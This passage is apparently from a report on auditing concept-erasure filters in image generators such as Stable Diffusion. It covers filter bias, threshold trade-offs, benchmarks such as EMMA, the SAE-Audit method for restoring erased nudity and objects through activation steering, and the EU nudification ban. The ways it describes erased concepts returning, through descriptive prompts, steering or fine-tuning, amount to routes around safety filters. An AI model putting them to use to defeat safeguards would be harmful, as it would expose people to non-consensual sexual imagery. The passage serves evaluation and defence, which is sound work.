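where sim is the CLIP similarity between two images. A positive score means that the neutral images look more like the images of men. Two further scores compare White people with Black people and with Asian people.

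In Wei and colleagues' results, ESD increased gender bias but not ethnic bias, although they conclude that it consistently amplifies both. The unmodified model's gender score was 0.005, and ESD raised it to between 0.007 and 0.014 in all five domains, which include objects and celebrities. Both ethnicity scores stayed the same or fell. CA, which fine-tunes the model to replace a concept with a substitute, raised both ethnicity scores in every domain, with the score for Black people rising from 0.031 to between 0.032 and 0.039. UCE and MACE had mixed effects. All these changes are at most about 0.01, and without error margins they are weak evidence of a real shift.

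These scores also don't measure whether a nudity filter blocks or alters harmless pictures of some groups more often than others, which is a more pressing question. Stable Diffusion produced explicit images for "japanese body" far more often than for the average country, so a filter that responds to the same association would probably also interfere more with harmless pictures of Japanese people.

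A direct test would use harmless prompts about swimmers, patients and dancers, and vary only the person's sex, ethnicity, age and build. The experimenter would then compare how often the filter blocks or visibly changes the image for each group.

### How many harmless images are worth losing?

No benchmark can determine how much over-removal is acceptable, because the answer depends on how bad the harm is. Let H be the cost of letting a harmful image through and C the cost of losing a harmless one. If an image has a probability p of being harmful, blocking it is worthwhile when pH > (1 − p)C, or equivalently when

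p > C/(C + H)

If letting a harmful image through is 500 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the filter should block anything with more than a 0.2% chance of being harmful. If it is only twice as bad, the threshold is 33%. Sexual images of children would justify a very low threshold, while mild nudity in a tool for adult artists would not.

Because harmful requests are rare, a stricter filter can block many more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. Suppose that 1,000 of a million requests would produce explicit images. A lenient filter stops 90% of these and blocks 0.5% of the harmless requests. A strict filter stops 99% and blocks 5%. The strict filter therefore stops 90 more explicit images but blocks about 45,000 more harmless requests, or about 500 for each additional explicit image.

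An operator can estimate such error rates with *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark with 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky and 1,785 unsafe ones, in nine categories. Its harmless prompts are deliberately difficult, so a filter will block a larger share of them than of harmless requests in ordinary use. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, the operator also needs a sample of real requests.

The people harmed by a filter's mistakes rarely choose its threshold. A lenient filter harms people who appear in sexual images without their consent and users who see explicit pictures they didn't ask for. A strict one mostly affects artists, anatomy teachers, swimwear sellers and perhaps groups that the model associates with nudity. A company that fears a scandal has an incentive to make the filter too strict, because it loses little when a teacher can't get a diagram.

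People can object more easily to a blocked request than to a silent change, because they may not notice that a model has left out a body or altered a wound. A filter that runs alongside the generator can also have different settings for a medical school and a children's app. Once a developer builds the removal into the weights or the shared encoder, everyone who uses that version gets the same compromise.

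## How can an auditor tell whether a concept is gone?

When a developer says a model can no longer produce nudity, the claim can mean three things, and an auditor needs a different kind of access to check each one.

| Question | Access an auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Is the concept absent from images made with ordinary prompts? | Permission to submit prompts and see the images |
| Can it return without a change to the weights? | The same for attacks with prompts; weights and activations for changes inside the model |
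| Has the internal representation of the concept changed? | Weights and activations of both the original and the edited model |

An auditor who can only use a hosted service can answer the first question and part of the second. A yes to the first question supports a claim of suppression but can't establish strict erasure, because no number of clean images can rule out a later explicit one, which would disprove erasure.

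An auditor can't be certain even that a concept is always suppressed. If none of n independent images shows the concept, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true rate is about 3/n. One clean image for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts would give a limit of 0.064%, or about 640 violations per million images from similar prompts. This assumes that the detector misses nothing. If it misses four in 19 explicit images, like the stricter nudity protocol mentioned earlier, the limit rises to about 800 per million.

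### How reliable are detectors and judges?

A detector's count depends on the choice of body parts and cut-off, and also on how well the detector works on the often strange-looking images that edited models produce.

Wei and colleagues tested three classifiers on everyday objects to choose one for EMMA, their benchmark. They hand-labeled images from models edited with ESD, UCE and MACE, then compared their labels with each classifier's. The score is the number of labels that appear on both lists, divided by the number of distinct labels across the two lists. If the hand labels are "bicycle" and "person" and the classifier's are "person" and "dog", the score is 1/3.

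| Classifier | Original model | Edited models |
|---|---|---|
| ML-Decoder, trained on the benchmark's object categories | 0.97 | 0.65 to 0.70 |
| CLIP with a fixed threshold | 0.97 | 0.49 to 0.52 |
| ShareGPT4V, a model that writes long captions | 1.00 | 0.35 to 0.40 |

The classifier that scored perfectly on images from the original model did worst on images from the edited models. The prompts may explain part of the drop, since they always named the object for the original model but sometimes only described it for the edited ones. Still, a classifier's accuracy on ordinary images is a poor guide to its accuracy in an audit.

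Chat models used as judges have similar problems. The judge that Cassano and colleagues used found artifacts in 39.5% of SAEmnesia's images, while people found them in 90.7%. It also flagged 10% of the unedited images, where people found none. With patch replacement, the judge flagged 14% and people 10%. Patch replacement's artifact rate was therefore about 26 points lower than SAEmnesia's by the judge's count and 81 points lower by the human count.

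An auditor can correct for such errors if the error rates stay the same from one set of images to another. The figures are consistent with a judge that flags about 43% of damaged images and 10% of clean ones, which would predict a rate of 13% for patch replacement, close to the actual 14%. But on the full set of images, the same judge flagged 49.8% of SAEmnesia's images, more than the 43% expected if every image were damaged, so the error rates from the small sample don't apply to the full set. An auditor therefore needs people to label a random sample of the images being audited.

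### Describing a concept without naming it

Many removal methods are trained or computed on the name of a concept, so a test that uses the same name is the easiest to pass. EMMA also includes prompts that leave the name out. For most concepts, ChatGPT wrote ten synonyms, five short descriptions and five long ones. One description of a dog is "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail and a playful demeanor". These prompts use ordinary language, unlike the prompts that attackers optimize against a model.

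To check that the descriptions were clear, Wei and colleagues asked four native English speakers to match 94 of them to the right concept out of five. The speakers chose correctly for 91% of the short descriptions and 93% of the long ones. For harmful content, they chose correctly for 79% of the short descriptions and 89% of the long ones.

The table shows how often the classifiers found the concept in the generated images. "Harmful content" covers seven categories, including sexual content, violence and hate.

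| Model | Object, named | Object, long description | Harmful content, named | Harmful content, long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 94.3% | 76.8% | 52.9% | 39.4% |
| ESD | 10.3% | 38.3% | 19.5% | 29.3% |
| UCE | 17.4% | 26.2% | 37.6% | 33.3% |
| MACE | 1.4% | 29.5% | 18.6% | 34.5% |

MACE seems to remove objects almost perfectly when the prompt names them, but almost a third of the images still show the object when the prompt describes it instead. For harmful content, MACE reduced the rate by about two thirds when the prompt named the category, but by only an eighth when the prompt described it. The results for harmful content are less certain than those for objects, because ChatGPT had instructions to keep the long descriptions "fully safe", which makes it debatable what a correct picture of them would show, and because the classifiers for hate or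 harassment have to judge from the image alone.

Such results can't be interpreted without the row for the unmodified model. The edited models almost never drew the right celebrity from a long description, but the original model also failed in 92.5% of cases, so their failures are weak evidence that editing removed the concept.

Wei and colleagues conclude that current methods remove concepts only superficially. The evidence supports this well for objects, since a model that still draws a dog has not lost the ability to draw dogs. Even if an edited model had passed every one of these tests, it might still have had the ability.

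### SAE-Audit: restoring the weakened features

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) looks inside the edited model for a remaining ability to generate the concept. Its method, SAE-Audit, takes a signal for the concept from the original model, adds it to the edited model's activations, and checks whether the concept comes back. The weights and the prompt stay the same.

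1. The auditor writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a cat or a dog on the same busy sidewalk. For nudity, the second prompt describes a clothed person in a similar scene. A pair counts only if the original model draws the concept and the edited model doesn't.
2. The auditor finds the three blocks of the denoiser, out of 38, where the original model responds most to the concept, and trains an SAE at each. The training data come only from the original model. An SAE trained on the edited model might never form features for a concept that the model no longer draws.
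3. The SAEs encode the activations of both models. A feature's response is its average value for prompts with the concept minus its average for the matching prompts without it. The auditor selects ten features per block that responded consistently in the original model and respond much less in the edited one.
4. The auditor turns the original responses of these 30 features back into activation vectors, one per block, and adds them to the edited model's activations at every image position and every denoising step.
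5. As a control, the auditor does the same with randomly chosen features that get the same values.

The selection in the third step uses the score A(1 − R). A is the size of a feature's average response in the original model divided by how much the response varies between prompts. R is the share of the response that remains after the edit, limited to between 0 and 1. If a "cat" feature has an average response of 0.8 that varies by 0.4, then A is 2. If the edit lowers the response to 0.2, then R is 0.25 and the score is 1.5. If the edit leaves the response at 0.8, the score is 0.

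The test needs a random control because any strong push on the activations changes the image, and some changed images could set off the detector by chance. Shi and colleagues count a concept as recovered if the selected features restore it at a rate at least 20 percentage points higher than the random ones do, and if the difference also passes a statistical test. They build the vectors from three kinds of scene, choose the strength using a fourth, and test on a fifth.

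The audit covered 13 concepts and six weight edits: UCE, MACE, two versions of ESD, and the newer SPEED and SDErasure. Of the 78 combinations, 11 had too few usable pairs. For each concept, the table gives the lowest and highest rates across the edits tested.

| Concept | Original model | Selected features restored | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 91% | 48–77% | 0–6% |
| Bicycle | 100% | 81–100% | 0–44% |
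| Truck | 100% | 34–96% | 0–8% |
| Fire hydrant | 100% | 18–100% | 0–9% |
| Cat | 100% | 10–81% | 0–6% |
| Seurat's style | 84% | 55–94% | 0–14% |
| Van Gogh's style | 68% | 0–15% | 0% |
| Kirchner's style | 89% | 0–15% | 0% |
| Monet's style | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Stormtrooper | 100% | 31–78% | 0% |
| Spider-Man | 100% | 3–55% | 0–5% |
| ASICS logo | 78% | 0–27% | 0–3% |
| Pikachu | 100% | 0–25% | 0–3% |

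Nudity and objects met the criterion in 26 of 28 combinations, compared with 14 of 39 for styles and copyrighted content, most of which returned rarely. Of these concepts, nudity matters most for a safety filter, and it came back after all five edits for which Shi and colleagues could test it.

### How firm are these results?

The rates are probably too high. Shi and colleagues ran every audit twice, with two ways of choosing the blocks, and the table shows whichever did better on the test images. One way recovered 22 of the 67 combinations and the other 37. They also made some design choices after looking at test results, and they call the whole comparison exploratory.

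They therefore repeated one case, cats removed with UCE, on new scenes with all settings fixed in advance. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images with the selected features and in none with random features. This gain of 15 points is below their 20-point criterion, and the rate for this case in the first experiment was 76%. However, the new test kept every prompt, including those for which the original model fails, and the detector found a cat in only 21 of that model's 48 images. A similar test on the newer generator Flux, with a breed of dog, gave nearly the same result for the selected features (11 of 48 images) as for random features (8 of 48).

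Detectors can also count a fragment of an object as a success. Some restored "cats" were fur without an animal, and restored bicycles often filled the picture with repeated frames, displacing the person the prompt asked for. To check for this, three people rated 20 images per condition for cats erased with UCE. With the selected features, they recognized a cat in 12 images, and the rest of the scene was also right in 10. With random features, they recognized a cat in 2 images, and the rest of the scene was also right in 1. The effect is real in this case, but nobody has done the same check for nudity.

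### Does the model still store the concept, or only respond to it?

Shi and colleagues caution that the added vectors come from the original model, so the concept may return because the audit supplied it. Recovery shows that the edited model still responds to the original model's signal for nudity, but not how much the edited model still stores about nudity.

In one test, they added an earlier version of the cat vectors to a model edited with ESD while it was generating images of dogs. No prompt mentioned a cat, but the detector found cats in 29 of 40 images, compared with 3 of 40 when they added random features. The vectors can evidently introduce a cat by themselves. They also have to be strong, since every successful recovery in an earlier set of 72 audits used at least eight times the original response.

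However, each vector is the same at every position in the picture, so it contains no information about layout. If a complete cat appears in the right place on the right street, the edited model must have supplied the arrangement of head, body and legs, which suggests that some ability to draw cats survived the edit. A patch of fur is much weaker evidence, because a model that can draw dogs can also draw fur.

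A stronger control would add the same kind of vector to a model that had never seen the concept in training. If a cat appeared there too, recovering one from an edited model would be only weak evidence that the model had retained the concept. If none appeared, recovery after an edit would be good evidence that the edit had only cut the connection between the word and the ability to draw a cat. This control would require two generators, one trained on data with the concept and one on data without it, which is expensive for a large model but feasible for a small one.

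The distinction matters less to an operator than it does for science, because the claim that the model "can't" produce nudity is too strong either way. The audit isn't a practical attack, since it requires the original model, which can already make the images. But it is useful as a warning that other ways of producing the concept, such as adversarial prompts, may work.

### Changed features are weak evidence of removal

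The third question is whether the representation has changed. An auditor can measure this with a before-and-after comparison of features, as in the two scores that Xiahou and colleagues propose for ConceptACP. This isn't enough to show that the concept is gone, because a model can still draw a concept after its features have changed a lot. SAE-Audit restores the features whose response fell most, and doing so often brought the concept back.

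The result also depends on how the auditor compares the models. The original and edited models draw different pictures from the same prompt, so their activations differ partly because the unfinished images differ. Shi and colleagues repeated the comparison for a model edited with UCE to remove cats, this time giving both models identical unfinished images. The features selected earlier still responded much less in the edited model, with median values of R between 0.03 and 0.13. But only 8 of the 30 top-ranked features were the same as before. The finding that the response to cats weakened is therefore more reliable than any particular list of weakened features.

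### What a dictionary audit can miss

A failure to restore a concept is, by itself, weak evidence that the concept is gone. Shi and colleagues also tried to restore styles with the plain difference of means, which uses no SAE. It restored styles in 37% of images on average, compared with 24% for the selected SAE features, and it brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner. The low rates for these painters in the table therefore reflect the audit's limits at least as much as the edits' success. Even for cats, the audit's features weren't the best choice. When Shi and colleagues selected features with SAeUron's score instead, at the same strength, the detector found a cat in 21 of 48 images instead of 8.

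A likely reason for the result with styles is that a few features, or even the whole dictionary, capture only part of a concept. The rest may be in the reconstruction error, which SAE-Audit leaves unchanged. A difference of means includes the part in the error.

An audit that relies on labels can also miss a concept, because it checks only the features that someone has named. If the "nudity" feature doesn't activate but three unlabeled features for skin, pose and body shape still do, the auditor concludes that the concept is gone. SAE-Audit avoids this by ranking all features by their response to paired prompts. But a person still has to name the concept and write the prompts, so the method can't detect a harm that nobody thought to test for.

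The data used to train the SAE also limit what an auditor can find. Shi and colleagues print three example prompts for nudity, of which two specify a woman and none specifies a man. An SAE trained on such prompts may have no good feature for male nudity, so an edit that removed only female nudity could pass the audit. The risk is realistic, because the keywords used in Interpret-then-Deactivate apparently missed features for male nudity. Low reconstruction error would not rule it out, because the error is an average over the same narrow data.

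All six methods in the audit change the weights. For a detachable filter such as SAeUron, the useful test is whether the concept returns while the filter is running.

### What a developer should publish

With the following information, an outsider could check most claims about a concept filter:

- **The concept list**, including the words or example images that define each entry. Stable Diffusion's developers withheld theirs.
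- **The thresholds and edit strengths**, along with the version of the model and the place where the filter acts.
- **Error rates for each category of harm**, for prompts that name the concept, describe it or try to evade the filter. The developer should give the unprotected model's rates next to them.
- **False alarms and damage** on harmless content that resembles each category.
- **The detector's own errors**, measured against people on images from the filtered model.

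The breakdown by category is essential because an average can hide a filter's poor performance in one category. If 1% of 900 nudity prompts and 40% of 100 violence prompts get through, the overall failure rate is only 4.9%.

Publishing thresholds makes it somewhat easier to craft images that stay just below them. A developer could give the exact values to accredited auditors and publish the resulting error rates, but outsiders would then have to trust the auditors. The case for secrecy is stronger for vectors that restore a concept. Shi and colleagues recommend reviewing these vectors before any release and prioritizing protocols and aggregate results.

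### The EU ban on nudification apps

No regulator or technical standard appears to require this kind of disclosure for concept filters. The best test case is the European Union's ban on "nudification" apps, which began to apply on December 2, 2026. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) identifies the ban's legal basis as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act.

Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the AI Act's new ban, which prohibits selling, deploying or using an AI system that generates realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. A second provision covers child sexual abuse material. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

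The ban also affects general-purpose generators. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) reports that providers may not place a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such material, for example safe prompt design or abuse detection. A concept filter could be one of these safeguards. But the provision on intimate images, as Jarovsky quotes it, contains no concept list, threshold or maximum error rate, so it is hard to tell what counts as "adequate". The European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The final guidelines would be a natural place to ask for error rates by category.

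Existing benchmarks would not be enough to show compliance. The ban depends on whether the person is identifiable and has consented, and no direction in a model's activations can represent consent. A provider can remove nudity altogether, which also blocks lawful images, or allow it and verify consent by other means. The tests described so far also start from a text prompt, whereas a nudification app usually starts from a photograph of a real person. In a relevant audit, the auditor would upload photographs of clothed adults who had agreed to the test, ask the system in many ways to undress them, and report how often it did. For child sexual abuse material, generating test images would be illegal in many countries, so auditors would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the model can produce nudity at all.

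Disclosure by large developers would also address only part of the problem. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, who were depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes. Manipulated images of eight of the women were online at the time. Most of the harm occurs on small sites, often outside the EU, and Shultz and colleagues want the rules to also cover the misuse of open-weight models. An audit that leaves the weights unchanged is too easy a test for such models. A developer who releases weights should also report how often the concept returns after someone fine-tunes the model, and how many images and hours of computing the fine-tuning took.
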